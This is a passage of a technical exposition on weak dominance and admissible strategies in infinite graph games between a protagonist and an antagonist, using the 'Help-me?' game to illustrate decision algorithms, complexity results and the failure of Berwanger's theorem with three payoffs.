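When σ₁ and σ₂ are each played against the same antagonist strategy τ, the two plays are identical until σ₁ and σ₂ prescribe different moves, because the antagonist's moves depend only on the history. If the plays differ, their longest common history h therefore ends at one of the protagonist's vertices, and σ₁(h) ≠ σ₂(h). After h, the histories differ, so τ may prescribe different moves in the two plays.

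The test is as follows. The strategy σ₂ fails to weakly dominate σ₁ exactly when there is a history h such that

1. h can occur under both σ₁ and σ₂;
2. h ends at one of the protagonist's vertices, where σ₁(h) ≠ σ₂(h);
3. cVal(h, σ₁) > aVal(h, σ₂).

Such a history is a witness of non-dominance. The third condition compares the best payoff still possible with σ₁ to the worst payoff still possible with σ₂.

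To prove the test correct, suppose first that no witness exists, and let τ be any strategy of the antagonist. If σ₁ and σ₂ produce the same play against τ, they get the same payoff. Otherwise, let h be the longest common history of the two plays. It satisfies the first two conditions, so it must fail the third, and therefore

p(σ₁, τ) ≤ cVal(h, σ₁) ≤ aVal(h, σ₂) ≤ p(σ₂, τ).

The first and last inequalities follow from the definitions of cVal and aVal. Since τ was arbitrary, σ₁ ⪯ σ₂.

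Suppose a witness h exists. Let τ₁ be an antagonist's strategy that gives σ₁ its best payoff after h, and let τ₂ be one that gives σ₂ its worst payoff after h. Let τ be the strategy that makes the antagonist's moves in h, then continues as τ₁ if the protagonist moves to σ₁(h) and as τ₂ if the protagonist moves to σ₂(h). The two cases can't conflict, because σ₁(h) and σ₂(h) are different vertices. Against τ, σ₁ gets cVal(h, σ₁) and σ₂ gets the smaller payoff aVal(h, σ₂), so σ₂ does not weakly dominate σ₁.

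The second half of the proof depends on the antagonist seeing which move the protagonist makes. The same antagonist can then be as helpful as possible after one move and as hostile as possible after the other, so the test compares a best case with a worst case.

### The test in the Help-me? game

Let h_k be the history in which the token has gone from v0 to v1 and back k times. Thus h_0 is v0, h_1 is v0 v1 v0, and so on. The strategies s_k and s_(k+1) agree until h_k. There s_k moves to l1, while s_(k+1) moves to v1 once more. No other history satisfies the first two conditions, so we need only the values at h_k:

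| Strategy | Move after h_k | aVal | cVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_k | l1 | 1 | 1 |
| s_(k+1) | v1, then l1 if the token returns | 1 | 2 |
| s_ω | v1, now and always | 0 | 2 |

The cooperative value of s_k and the antagonistic value of s_(k+1) are both 1. The first does not exceed the second, so there is no witness, and s_k ⪯ s_(k+1). In the other direction, the cooperative value of s_(k+1) is 2, which exceeds the antagonistic value of s_k, which is 1. So h_k is a witness, and s_k does not weakly dominate s_(k+1). Therefore s_k ≺ s_(k+1).

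The strategies s_k and s_ω also diverge at h_k. Here 1 > 0, so s_ω does not weakly dominate s_k, and 2 > 1, so s_k does not weakly dominate s_ω. The history h_k is thus a witness in both directions, and the strategies are incomparable. The proof also gives antagonists that show this. An antagonist who never helps gives s_k the payoff 1 and s_ω the payoff 0. One who returns the token k times and then helps gives s_k the payoff 1 and s_ω the payoff 2.

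We can picture the values of a strategy after h as an interval from aVal to cVal. For σ₂ to weakly dominate σ₁, the interval of σ₁ must lie below that of σ₂ at every history where the two strategies diverge, although the top of σ₁'s interval may touch the bottom of σ₂'s. At h_k, the interval of s_k is the single point 1. This point is the bottom of s_(k+1)'s interval, which runs from 1 to 2, but it lies inside s_ω's interval, which runs from 0 to 2.

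The test also implies that two strategies σ₁ and σ₂ weakly dominate each other only if all four of their values are equal at every history h where they choose different moves. At such a history, both cVal(h, σ₁) ≤ aVal(h, σ₂) and cVal(h, σ₂) ≤ aVal(h, σ₁) must hold, which forces all four to be equal because aVal never exceeds cVal. The choice between the two moves then doesn't affect the payoff, whatever the antagonist does.

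The next table shows how much the comparison depends on the order of the outcomes. The payoff of l1 changes, while l2 is still worth 2 and endless play 0. Each interval gives the values at h_k.

| Payoff of l1 | s_k | s_(k+1) | s_ω | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 to −1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | s_k ≺ s_(k+1) ≺ s_ω |
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | s_k ≺ s_(k+1) ≺ s_ω |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | s_k ≺ s_(k+1), and s_ω is incomparable with both |
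| 3 | 3 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 2 | s_ω ≺ s_(k+1) ≺ s_k |

If l1 is worth no more than endless play, the protagonist loses nothing by waiting for ever, so s_ω dominates every s_k. Basset and colleagues point out this dominance for the win-or-lose version, in which l1 is worth 0 and l2 is worth 1. If l1 is worth more than l2, leaving at once is best. s_k and s_ω are incomparable only when the payoff of l1 lies strictly between those of endless play and l2.

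### A game that decides dominance

The test can still involve infinitely many histories, but finitely many checks are enough if both strategies have finite memory. Basset and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then decide whether σ₁ ⪯ σ₂ in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input size. The input consists of the game graph and two automata, M₁ for σ₁ and M₂ for σ₂.

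Their proof constructs a new game between two players called Challenger and Prover. Challenger tries to show that σ₂ does not weakly dominate σ₁, and Prover tries to stop this. The game goes through four stages:

1. Challenger moves a token through the original graph while both automata read the vertices it visits. At the antagonist's vertices, Challenger may choose any edge. At the protagonist's vertices, Challenger has to make the move that both automata prescribe.
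2. When the automata prescribe different moves, the shared part of the play ends. Challenger announces two possible payoffs, c and a, with c > a. The announcement means that σ₁ can still get c and σ₂ can still get a.
3. Prover contests one of the two numbers. This is Prover's only move in the game.
4. If Prover contests c, the token continues with M₁ alone, and Challenger, who still makes the antagonist's moves, has to produce a play with payoff c. If Prover contests a, the token continues with M₂ alone, and Challenger has to produce a play with payoff a.

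To produce a non-zero payoff, Challenger has to reach the leaf with that payoff, while to produce a payoff of 0, Challenger has to avoid every leaf with a non-zero payoff. Challenger loses if the first stage never ends, because the two strategies then produce the same play.

Challenger announces both numbers before Prover chooses, so a winning strategy for Challenger must be able to justify both. It therefore produces two plays, one for each of Prover's choices, which share a history h of the original game at which σ₁ and σ₂ move differently. The first play shows that σ₁ can get c after h, so cVal(h, σ₁) ≥ c. The second shows that σ₂ can get a after h, so aVal(h, σ₂) ≤ a. Since c > a, the history h is a witness of non-dominance.

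Conversely, if a witness h exists, Challenger can win by following h and announcing c = cVal(h, σ₁) and a = aVal(h, σ₂). Each of these values has a continuation that attains it, and Challenger follows whichever one Prover asks for. Challenger therefore wins exactly when σ₂ does not weakly dominate σ₁.

The new game is not much larger than the input. Suppose the original graph has N vertices, the automata have d₁ and d₂ memory states, and there are r possible payoffs, counting 0. A position in the first stage consists of a vertex and one memory state of each automaton. The last stage needs a separate copy of the graph for each payoff Challenger may have announced. The right-hand column gives the numbers for s_2, whose automaton has three states, and s_ω, whose automaton has one.

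| Part of the new game | Number of vertices | For s_2 and s_ω |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part of the play | d₁ × N × d₂ | 12 |
| Continuations with M₁ | r × d₁ × N | 36 |
| Continuations with M₂ | r × d₂ × N | 12 |
| Announcements | r(r − 1)/2 for each position where the automata differ | 3 |

The 63 vertices in this example include many that the token can't reach from the start. The two automata differ in only one position, when the token is at v0 and s_2 has already sent it to v1 twice, so there are only three possible announcements: c = 1 with a = 0, c = 2 with a = 0, and c = 2 with a = 1.

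Finding the winner is easy, because only Challenger moves after Prover's choice. For each announcement that Challenger can reach, the algorithm checks whether there is a suitable continuation for c and another for a. Each check is a one-player reachability or safety problem, and there are at most polynomially many checks.

### The same comparison as a path search

We can also decide weak dominance without Challenger and Prover. With both strategies fixed, only the antagonist chooses, so the algorithm can find the right values of c and a by path search instead of trying every pair:

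1. Form the product of the game graph with M₁, and compute cVal for every pair of a vertex and a memory state.
2. Form the product of the game graph with M₂, and compute aVal for every such pair.
3. Form the joint product of the graph with both automata, and search it from the starting position. Follow all of the antagonist's moves, but follow the protagonist's move only if the automata agree on it.
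4. At each position where they differ, compare the value of cVal for σ₁ with the value of aVal for σ₂. If the first is greater, stop and answer that σ₂ does not weakly dominate σ₁.
5. If the search finishes without finding such a position, answer that it does.

Infinitely many histories may lead to the same position in the joint product, but we need to check each position only once. If two histories lead to the same vertex and the same two memory states, each strategy allows exactly the same continuations after both. Payoffs are prefix-independent, so these continuations also have the same payoffs after both histories, and either both histories are witnesses or neither is.

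If the original graph has m edges, the joint product has at most d₁ × d₂ × m edges. The linear-time backward search for cVal also finds aVal if we reverse the order of the payoffs. The whole comparison therefore takes O(d₁d₂m) time, plus the time for sorting.

A negative answer comes with evidence that is easy to check. The search finds a path to a position where the strategies differ. A shortest such path visits no position twice, so if a witness exists, there is one with at most d₁ × N × d₂ vertices. The antagonist in the proof also needs only finite memory, because after the witness they can follow a path that reaches a leaf or goes round a cycle for ever.

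To determine how two strategies compare, we run the algorithm in both directions. If both answers are positive, the strategies have the same payoff against every antagonist. If only one is positive, one strategy dominates the other, and if both are negative, the strategies are incomparable.

### s_2 against s_ω, step by step

We can call the memory states of s_2 0, 1 and 2, after the number of times it has sent the token to v1. Since s_ω has only one memory state, we can leave it out of the notation. From the start, the search reaches these positions:

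| Position | Move of s_2 | Move of s_ω | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0, state 0 | v1 | v1 | continues to v1, state 1 |
| v1, state 1 | – | – | follows both antagonist moves, to l2 and to v0 |
| v0, state 1 | v1 | v1 | continues to v1, state 2 |
| v1, state 2 | – | – | follows both antagonist moves, to l2 and to v0 |
| v0, state 2 | l1 | v1 | compares the values |

The search also reaches l2 in states 1 and 2. Nothing more can happen there, and both strategies get 2.

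At v0 in state 2, the product with s_2 has a single path, which leads to l1, so aVal and cVal are both 1 for s_2. For s_ω, aVal is 0 and cVal is 2, as at the start.

To test whether s_ω weakly dominates s_2, we compare cVal for s_2 with aVal for s_ω. Since 1 > 0, it does not. To test the reverse, we compare cVal for s_ω with aVal for s_2. Since 2 > 1, s_2 does not weakly dominate s_ω either, so the strategies are incomparable. The witness in both directions is v0 v1 v0 v1 v0.

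In the first test, Challenger wins by returning the token twice and announcing c = 1 and a = 0. If Prover contests c = 1, the token goes to l1. If Prover contests a = 0, Challenger keeps returning the token forever. Challenger would lose by announcing c = 2, because Prover could contest it and s_2 can no longer reach l2.

By contrast, the search finds that s_3 weakly dominates s_2. The strategies first differ after the same history as before, when s_3 has one more visit to v1 left. There, cVal for s_2 and aVal for s_3 are both 1, and the strategies differ at no other position the search finds. In the corresponding game, Challenger can't announce payoffs c and a with c > a and justify both.

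### Other kinds of payoff

The comparison also works when payoffs don't come from leaves. Pauly (2018) notes in *Parameterized Games and Parameterized Automata* that the construction works, with small adjustments, for any finite set of payoffs with ω-regular conditions. These are conditions on infinite plays that a finite automaton can check, such as visiting a certain vertex infinitely often. The shared part of the play stays the same, but Challenger's task in the last stage may be harder than reaching or avoiding leaves.

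Checking a strategy can be much harder when the player's preferences take a more general form. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) studies games in which an automaton defines which of two plays the player prefers. In these games, deciding whether a given finite-memory strategy is optimal is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time method is very unlikely to exist. This problem compares a strategy with all possible alternatives rather than with one given rival, so the two results concern different tasks. Still, they show that a strategy can be hard to judge even when a finite automaton describes it.

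### Why the strategies need finite memory

An algorithm needs a finite input, and most strategies have no finite description. Basset and colleagues give an example by adding a new starting vertex to the Help-me? game, where the antagonist can keep the token for any number of turns before the rest of the game begins. The protagonist can then let the number of visits to v1 depend on how long the antagonist waited. If the antagonist waited n turns, the protagonist offers f(n) chances to help and then leaves for l1.

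Every function f from the natural numbers to the natural numbers gives a different strategy. There are uncountably many such functions but only countably many finite texts, so no notation can describe all these strategies. The strategy for g weakly dominates the strategy for f exactly when f(n) ≤ g(n) for every n.

An algorithm can't always compare two strategies even if each is given as a computer program. For any program P, let f(n) = 1 for every n, and let g(n) = 0 if P halts at exactly step n and g(n) = 1 otherwise. A computer can follow either strategy, since it can run P for n steps before choosing a move. If P never halts, the two strategies are the same. If P halts at step n, then after the antagonist has waited n turns, f offers one chance of help and g offers none, so g does not weakly dominate f. An algorithm that could always decide whether g weakly dominates f would therefore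 solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

An algorithm that could compare all such strategies could therefore decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The program for g has a finite text, but its memory has no fixed limit, because it has to count the turns and track a computation that may grow indefinitely.

With a finite automaton, there are only finitely many combinations of vertex and memory state, so the search can examine all of them. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) allows memory structures that can have several possible transitions, so one structure can describe a whole set of strategies. But the comparison algorithm requires a deterministic structure, which has exactly one transition for each situation and therefore describes exactly one strategy.

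The running time is polynomial in the number of memory states, not in the length of the strategy's shortest description. Writing "s_1000000" takes a few characters, but an ordinary automaton for this strategy has 1,000,001 states. To compare it with s_1000001, the search may have to follow the token through a million round trips before it reaches the first difference. Searching separately for each k also can't prove that s_k ≺ s_(k+1) for all k, since there are infinitely many pairs. For the Help-me? game, the calculation at h_k proves this for every k at once.

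## Which strategies cannot be improved, and how are they recognised?

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. A protagonist whose strategy is not admissible can switch to one whose payoff is never lower and sometimes higher. In the Help-me? game, s_(k+1) dominates s_k for every k, so none of s_0, s_1, s_2, … is admissible. The one remaining strategy, s_ω, is the only one that can end with a payoff of 0, but it is admissible because it is incomparable with every s_k.

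The comparison algorithm can't show that a strategy is admissible, because it takes one rival strategy at a time and there are usually infinitely many. Brenguier and colleagues found a test that compares the strategy's values with those of the vertices it leads to, without considering any rivals. The test extends earlier results on games that can only be won or lost.

### When the protagonist cannot force a win

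Dietmar Berwanger began the study of admissibility in infinite games on graphs in 2007. Berwanger proved that in win-or-lose games with any number of players, every strategy is either admissible or dominated by an admissible one. Players of such games can therefore ignore inadmissible strategies without losing anything.

Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, reached the same notion by asking how a player should continue from a vertex where no strategy guarantees a win. The classical theory treats all strategies as equally good there, but a player who keeps trying may still win, because the opponent may not be hostile. When a game models the scheduler of an operating system, for example, the opponent is the set of applications it schedules, whose behaviour may be random or even helpful. A model may also give the opponent more moves than it has in reality.

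Faella compares several definitions of a good strategy, including these:

- A winning strategy wins from every vertex where the player can force a win.
- A strongly winning strategy wins after every history that can occur under it and from which the player can force a win.
- A cooperatively strongly winning strategy can still win with help after every history that can occur under it and from which such a win is possible.
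- An optimal strategy has the highest probability of winning against an opponent who picks every move at random, with equal probabilities.

A strongly winning strategy wins from every vertex it reaches where the player can force a win, including those reached only because the opponent made a mistake. Faella proves that a strategy is admissible exactly when it is both strongly winning and cooperatively strongly winning.

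The four-vertex graph of the Help-me? game shows how the definitions differ. For each of three win-or-lose goals, the table lists the strategies from v0 that satisfy each definition.

| Goal | Winning | Optimal | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach l1 or l2 | every s_k | every s_k, and s_ω | every s_k |
| Reach l2 | all, since nobody can force a win | s_ω | s_ω |
| Avoid both leaves | all, since nobody can force a win | all | s_ω |

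If the goal is to reach either leaf, s_ω wins with probability 1 against the random antagonist, who eventually moves to l2. But it loses to an antagonist who always returns the token, whereas s_0 wins against every antagonist. If the goal is to avoid both leaves, every strategy loses to the random antagonist with probability 1, so all count as optimal. But s_ω is the only strategy that can win, which it does against an antagonist who always returns the token.

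An admissible strategy may also not be optimal. Suppose the protagonist chooses between two vertices controlled by the antagonist. One leads to a winning leaf and a losing leaf, and the other leads to a winning leaf and two losing leaves. Both choices are admissible, since the antagonist might help after one and not after the other, but only the first is optimal. Faella rejects optimality as a general standard because an optimal strategy may fail to win when the player could force a win. For some applications, Faella suggests a strategy that is strongly winning, and optimal wherever the player can't force a win.

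For many win-or-lose goals, including reachability and safety, Faella's algorithm finds a positional admissible strategy:

1. Find the vertices where the player can force a win, and a positional strategy that does so.
2. At those vertices, delete all of the player's moves except the ones that this strategy uses.
3. In the remaining graph, find a positional strategy that wins with help wherever help makes a win possible.

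The running time grows no faster than that of finding a positional winning strategy. Some other goals require memory. In one of Faella's examples, the player has to visit marked vertices at least twice. At one vertex, they can move to a marked vertex, which gives them exactly one more visit, or to a vertex where the opponent decides whether they get two more or none. The player should take the certain visit if they have already made one, and otherwise leave the choice to the opponent, because one more visit would not be enough. The right move depends on the past because this goal is not prefix-independent.

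### A test based on values

With more than two payoffs, we also have to consider how much a strategy may win. Let σ be a strategy of the protagonist, and let h be a history that can occur under σ and ends at one of the protagonist's vertices, v. The strategy passes the test of Brenguier and colleagues at h if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- Hope: cVal(h, σ) > aVal(v).
- Certainty: aVal(h, σ) = cVal(h, σ) = aVal(v) = acVal(v).

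Brenguier and colleagues prove that a strategy σ is admissible if and only if it satisfies one of two conditions at every history consistent with σ. Let v be the last vertex of the history. The hope condition holds if σ may still yield a higher payoff than the protagonist could guarantee from v. The certainty condition holds if σ yields exactly that guaranteed payoff, whatever the antagonist does, and no strategy with the same guarantee could ever yield more.

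In the Help-me? game, aVal(v0) = 1 and acVal(v0) = 2. The strategy s_ω always meets the hope condition because its cooperative value is 2 whenever the token is at v0. The strategy s_k meets the hope condition for the first k visits, but fails the test after h_k, when it is about to move to l1. Both of its values are then 1, which is not more than aVal(v0), so the hope condition fails. The certainty condition also fails because acVal(v0) is 2, which means the protagonist could keep the guarantee of 1 and still have a chance of 2.

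If the only payoffs are 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, the test reduces to Faella's theorem. When the protagonist can force a win from v, aVal(v) = 1. No payoff is higher, so σ must guarantee a win. Otherwise, aVal(v) = 0, and σ passes if it can win with help or if no strategy can win from v even with help.

### Why the test is correct

Suppose first that σ fails at h. Basset and colleagues write this as a chain of inequalities,

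aVal(h, σ) ≤ cVal(h, σ) ≤ aVal(v) ≤ acVal(v),

where at least one inequality is strict. The first and last hold for every strategy and vertex. The middle one holds because the hope condition fails, and the four values can't all be equal because the certainty condition fails.

To improve σ, let σ′ agree with σ until h occurs and then switch to the two-state strategy that attains both aVal(v) and acVal(v). If h never occurs, σ and σ′ produce the same play. If h occurs, σ yields a payoff of at most cVal(h, σ) ≤ aVal(v), and σ′ yields at least aVal(v). Therefore σ ⪯ σ′.

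The strict inequality determines an antagonist against whom σ′ does better than σ. If it is one of the first two, then aVal(h, σ) < aVal(v), and an antagonist who plays h and is then as hostile as possible to σ gives σ less than aVal(v). If it is the last one, an antagonist who plays h and then helps σ′ gives σ′ acVal(v), while σ never gets more than aVal(v). In both cases σ′ dominates σ.

Conversely, suppose that σ passes everywhere and that some σ′ weakly dominates it. We show that the two strategies have the same payoff against every antagonist. This is clear if they produce the same play. Otherwise, let h be the longest common history of the two plays, and v its last vertex. Since h is not a witness of non-dominance,

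cVal(h, σ) ≤ aVal(h, σ′) ≤ aVal(v).

The hope condition therefore fails at h, so the certainty condition must hold, and σ yields exactly aVal(v). The inequalities now give aVal(h, σ′) = aVal(v), so by the definition of acVal, σ′ can yield at most acVal(v), which here equals aVal(v). Both strategies therefore yield aVal(v), so σ′ does not dominate σ.

### A move cannot be judged alone

The test must apply to the whole strategy, not just to its next move, as an example by Brenguier and colleagues shows. In a simplified version, the protagonist starts at a and can take a leaf worth 5 or move to b. At b, they can take a leaf worth 3 or move to c, where the antagonist chooses between leaves worth 2 and 9.

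Taking the 3 is reasonable if the game starts at b, because it is the most the protagonist can guarantee and moving to c risks getting only 2. But if the game starts at a, moving to b and taking the 3 is worse than taking the 5 at once. This strategy fails the test at a, where its cooperative value is 3 and aVal(a) = 5. Giving up a certain 5 is reasonable only for a chance of more, which requires moving from b to c. The move from a to b can therefore be part of an admissible or an inadmissible strategy, depending on what the protagonist plans to do at b.

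A strategy that is admissible from the start stays admissible after every history it can lead to, because it also passes the test at all later histories, but a strategy that is admissible after a later history need not be admissible from the start. Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas (2013), in *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*, count this persistence among the advantages of admissibility over Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

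The same paper shows that, in win-or-lose safety games, admissible strategies can be recognised by checking single moves. Each vertex gets the value 1 if the player can force a win from it, −1 if they can't win even with help, and 0 otherwise. A strategy is then admissible exactly when it never makes a move that lowers this value, provided the vertices also record who has already lost. This rule is not enough for reachability games. If the target on the four-vertex graph is {l1, l2}, both v0 and v1 have value 1, so s_ω never lowers the value, but it may never reach the target.

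### Two families that always pass

The 2016 paper by Brenguier and colleagues describes two families of strategies that are always admissible. A strongly cooperative-optimal strategy puts the best possible payoff first. After every history that can occur under it, with last vertex v,

- if cVal(v) > aVal(v), its cooperative value is cVal(v);
- if cVal(v) = aVal(v), its antagonistic value is aVal(v).

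Such a strategy meets the hope condition in the first case and the certainty condition in the second.

A worst-case cooperative optimal strategy prioritises the guaranteed payoff. After every history that can occur under it, its antagonistic value is aVal(v) and its cooperative value is acVal(v). If acVal(v) > aVal(v), the strategy meets the hope condition. Otherwise, all four values are equal and it meets the certainty condition.

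An admissible strategy can also belong to neither family. Suppose the protagonist has a third move, to a vertex d where the antagonist chooses between leaves worth 1 and 7.

| Strategy from a | aVal | cVal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | 5 | 5 | admissible, worst-case cooperative optimal |
| Move to b, take the 3 | 3 | 3 | not admissible |
| Move to b, then to c | 2 | 9 | admissible, strongly cooperative-optimal |
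| Move to d | 1 | 7 | admissible, in neither family |

Moving to d has lower worst and best payoffs than moving to c. It is still admissible, because the antagonist might choose the 7 at d and the 2 at c. Admissibility rules out only strategies that the protagonist can improve without risk, so it may leave some that most players would reject.

The Help-me? game has no worst-case cooperative optimal strategy. Such a strategy would have to guarantee a payoff of 1 and allow a payoff of 2 at every visit to v0. To allow 2, it must move to v1 each time, but then it is s_ω and guarantees only 0. s_1 has the required values at the start, but can no longer achieve 2 once the token returns to v0. A dominated strategy such as s_1 can therefore have the best combination of values at the first vertex.

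By contrast, every one of these games has a strongly cooperative-optimal strategy that is positional. At vertices where aVal and cVal are equal, the protagonist follows a positional strategy that guarantees this value. At other vertices with a positive cVal, they take a shortest path to the leaf with that payoff. At the remaining vertices, where cVal is zero or negative, they move to any successor with the same cVal. On the Help-me? graph this gives s_ω, because the shortest path from v0 to l2 goes through v1.

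Therefore every generalised safety/reachability game has an admissible strategy. Brenguier and colleagues prove the same for any payoffs, as long as some strategy attains aVal and some strategy attains cVal after every history. Without this condition, an admissible strategy may not exist, as in their game where a player can always add one more rewarded visit before leaving. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) proves that admissible strategies always exist in win-or-lose games with simultaneous moves and randomised strategies.

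### Why Berwanger's theorem holds

By Berwanger's theorem, every inadmissible strategy is dominated by an admissible one, which is a stronger result than the existence of admissible strategies. We can prove the theorem with the value test for our games with two payoffs, 0 for a loss and 1 for a win.

Let σ be a strategy that is not admissible. Let σ* follow σ until the first history where σ fails the test, and then follow a strongly cooperative-optimal strategy from there. Suppose σ fails at a history that ends at v.

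- If the protagonist can force a win from v, σ fails because it might lose. The new strategy is certain to win.
- If the protagonist can't force a win from v, σ fails because it is certain to lose although help could produce a win. The new strategy can win with help.

The switch never lowers the payoff and sometimes raises it, so σ* dominates σ. The strategy σ* also passes the test everywhere. After the switch, it passes because it is strongly cooperative-optimal. Before the switch, it passes because σ passes and σ* does at least as well against every antagonist. If σ could win with help, or was certain to win, the same is true of σ*. If no strategy could win even with help, none can fail the test.

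The proof relies on there being only two payoffs, because then trying for the higher one never puts a guarantee at risk. A protagonist who can guarantee the higher payoff can't do any better, and one who can't is guaranteed only the lower payoff, so trying for more risks nothing. With a third payoff in between, trying for the highest can put a guarantee at risk. In the Help-me? game, switching from s_k to s_ω gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1 for a possible 2, and no admissible strategy dominates s_k.

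### Checking a finite-memory strategy

For a finite-memory strategy, an algorithm can carry out the test in polynomial time. As in the comparison of two strategies, one check for each pair of a vertex and a memory state is enough:

1. Compute aVal and acVal for every vertex of the game graph.
2. Compute the strategy's aVal and cVal at every pair, by path search in the product of the graph with the strategy's automaton.
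3. At every pair that the token can reach and whose vertex belongs to the protagonist, check the hope and certainty conditions.
4. If some pair meets neither condition, answer that the strategy is not admissible. Otherwise, answer that it is.

For a graph with m edges and n leaves and an automaton with d states, the first step takes O(mn) time and the rest O(dm), plus the time for sorting the payoffs. The algorithm never has to construct rival strategies, because the values of the vertices already account for everything such strategies could achieve.

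For s_2, whose memory state counts the moves to v1, there are three pairs to check. All three have the same vertex values, aVal(v0) = 1 and acVal(v0) = 2.

| Pair | aVal of s_2 | cVal of s_2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0, state 0 | 1 | 2 | passes, hope |
| v0, state 1 | 1 | 2 | passes, hope |
| v0, state 2 | 1 | 1 | fails |

If a strategy fails at some pair, the protagonist can improve it by switching, from that pair onwards, to a strategy that attains both aVal(v0) and acVal(v0), such as s_1. The switch adds one more move to v1 before the protagonist leaves for l1, so the improved strategy is s_3.

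### Other ways to score a play

The test also works for payoffs that come from weights on the edges. Brenguier and colleagues consider five measures:

- Inf and Sup are the smallest and the largest weight on the play.
- LimInf and LimSup are the smallest and the largest weight that occurs infinitely often.
- The mean payoff is the long-run average weight.

Our games are a special case. If the loop at each leaf has that leaf's payoff as its weight and all other edges have weight 0, then LimInf, LimSup and the mean payoff all equal the payoff of the play. Inf and Sup are not prefix-independent, because an early weight can decide the result. We can remove this dependence by storing the smallest weight so far (for Inf) or the largest (for Sup) in the vertices of a larger graph.

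Admissible strategies exist for all five measures. To study what happens when several players use them, Brenguier and colleagues also describe the plays that admissible strategies can produce. At each of the protagonist's vertices v on such a play, at least one of the following must hold:

- the play pays more than aVal(v);
- later in the play, the antagonist passes up a move to a vertex whose cVal is greater than aVal(v);
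- the play pays exactly aVal(v), this equals acVal(v), and aVal stays the same from then on.

In the Help-me? game, the endless play between v0 and v1 qualifies, because the antagonist keeps declining to move to l2. A play that ends in l1 does not qualify, because at the last visit to v0 its payoff is no more than the guaranteed 1, the antagonist has no more moves, and acVal(v0) is 2.

One can write these conditions as a formula of temporal logic, a language for properties of infinite sequences, and use the formula to answer questions about all admissible strategies at once.

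| Question | Inf, Sup, LimInf, LimSup | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given finite-memory strategy admissible? | polynomial time | in NP ∩ coNP |
| If all players use admissible strategies, does every play have a given property? | decidable | decidable |
| Does a player have an admissible strategy that ensures a given property against all admissible strategies of the others? | decidable | left open |

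A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if both positive and negative answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, though it may not be able to find the answers quickly. For the mean payoff, the first step of the algorithm is the difficult one, because computing aVal means solving a zero-sum mean-payoff game. The third question was still open for the mean payoff in 2016 because it leads to games that combine averages with temporal properties, and no one had found an algorithm for such games or proved them undecidable.

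Players who expect each other to use only admissible strategies can repeat the elimination, because a strategy may become inadmissible once the others have discarded some of their own. For win-or-lose games, Berwanger gave a procedure based on tree automata, but its running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The 2013 paper by Brenguier and colleagues replaces it with a method that needs only polynomial memory. It decides whether the strategies that survive every round of elimination allow one given group of players to win while another loses. This problem is PSPACE-complete even for safety and reachability goals.

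## Why can a strategy be improved for ever without reaching a best one?

By Berwanger's theorem, a player in a win-or-lose game can replace any inadmissible strategy with an admissible one that dominates it. This fails in the Help-me? game, which has three payoffs. The strategy s_(k+1) dominates s_k for every k, so a protagonist can keep improving by switching from s_0 to s_1, then to s_2, and so on. The only admissible strategy, s_ω, dominates none of them. Brenguier and colleagues already used essentially this game in 2016 to show that the theorem fails for more than two payoffs.

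As k grows, s_k yields 2 against a larger set of antagonists, while from s_1 onwards the guaranteed payoff stays at 1 and the maximum at 2. A strategy that weakly dominated every s_k would have to yield 2 against every antagonist who ever helps and at least 1 against one who never does. For this, the protagonist would have to know at v0 whether help is still to come. The protagonist cannot know this, because after any number of refusals, an antagonist who will help next time has behaved exactly like one who never will.

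The strategy s_ω is not the best one, even though it is the limit of the strategies s_k, in the sense that it agrees with s_k on the first k visits to v0. Its payoff need not be the limit of their payoffs. Against an antagonist who never helps, every s_k gets 1 but s_ω gets 0.

### What causes the failure

We can find the cause by changing the payoffs of the leaves. In this table, help comes "in time" if it comes on one of the first k visits to v1.

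| Payoffs of l1 and l2 | s_k, help in time | s_k, no help in time | s_ω, help at some point | s_ω, no help ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the two win-or-lose versions, l1 is worth no more than endless play, so s_ω dominates every s_k. With payoffs 1 and 2, the protagonist can lose a guaranteed payoff of 1 by waiting for ever.

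The failure therefore requires at least three payoffs: 0 for endless play, a positive payoff that the player can guarantee, and a higher one to hope for. This is why it can't happen in a win-or-lose game, which has only two. But three payoffs are not always enough. In unbounded chess, where the payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, a player who can guarantee a positive payoff can guarantee 1, the highest possible, so they have no reason to wait.

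### Should a player discard every dominated strategy?

If the protagonist of the Help-me? game discards every dominated strategy, only s_ω remains, and it is the only strategy that can end with 0. A cautious player would rather keep the 1 that every s_k guarantees. Such a player can reasonably object to discarding s_k in favour of s_{k+1}, since s_{k+1} is itself discarded in favour of s_{k+2}.

Economists met the same difficulty in mechanism design, where a designer writes a game's rules so that the players' choices lead to acceptable outcomes. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, showed that under a basic condition on preferences, a designer can implement any rule about which outcomes are acceptable, assuming only that players avoid dominated strategies. The construction rewards the player who announces the highest integer. Every announcement is then worse than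 a higher one, and the designer can use these endless chains to make unwanted strategies dominated. According to Carroll (2014), in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, economists generally consider this use of infinite chains unpalatable.

Jackson's remedy was to require the mechanism to be bounded, which means that every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated one. Berwanger proved this property for win-or-lose games. A mechanism with finitely many strategies is bounded, because a player who keeps switching to a better strategy eventually runs out of better ones. This argument doesn't apply to the Help-me? game, where the graph is finite but the protagonist has infinitely many strategies, and the game isn't bounded.

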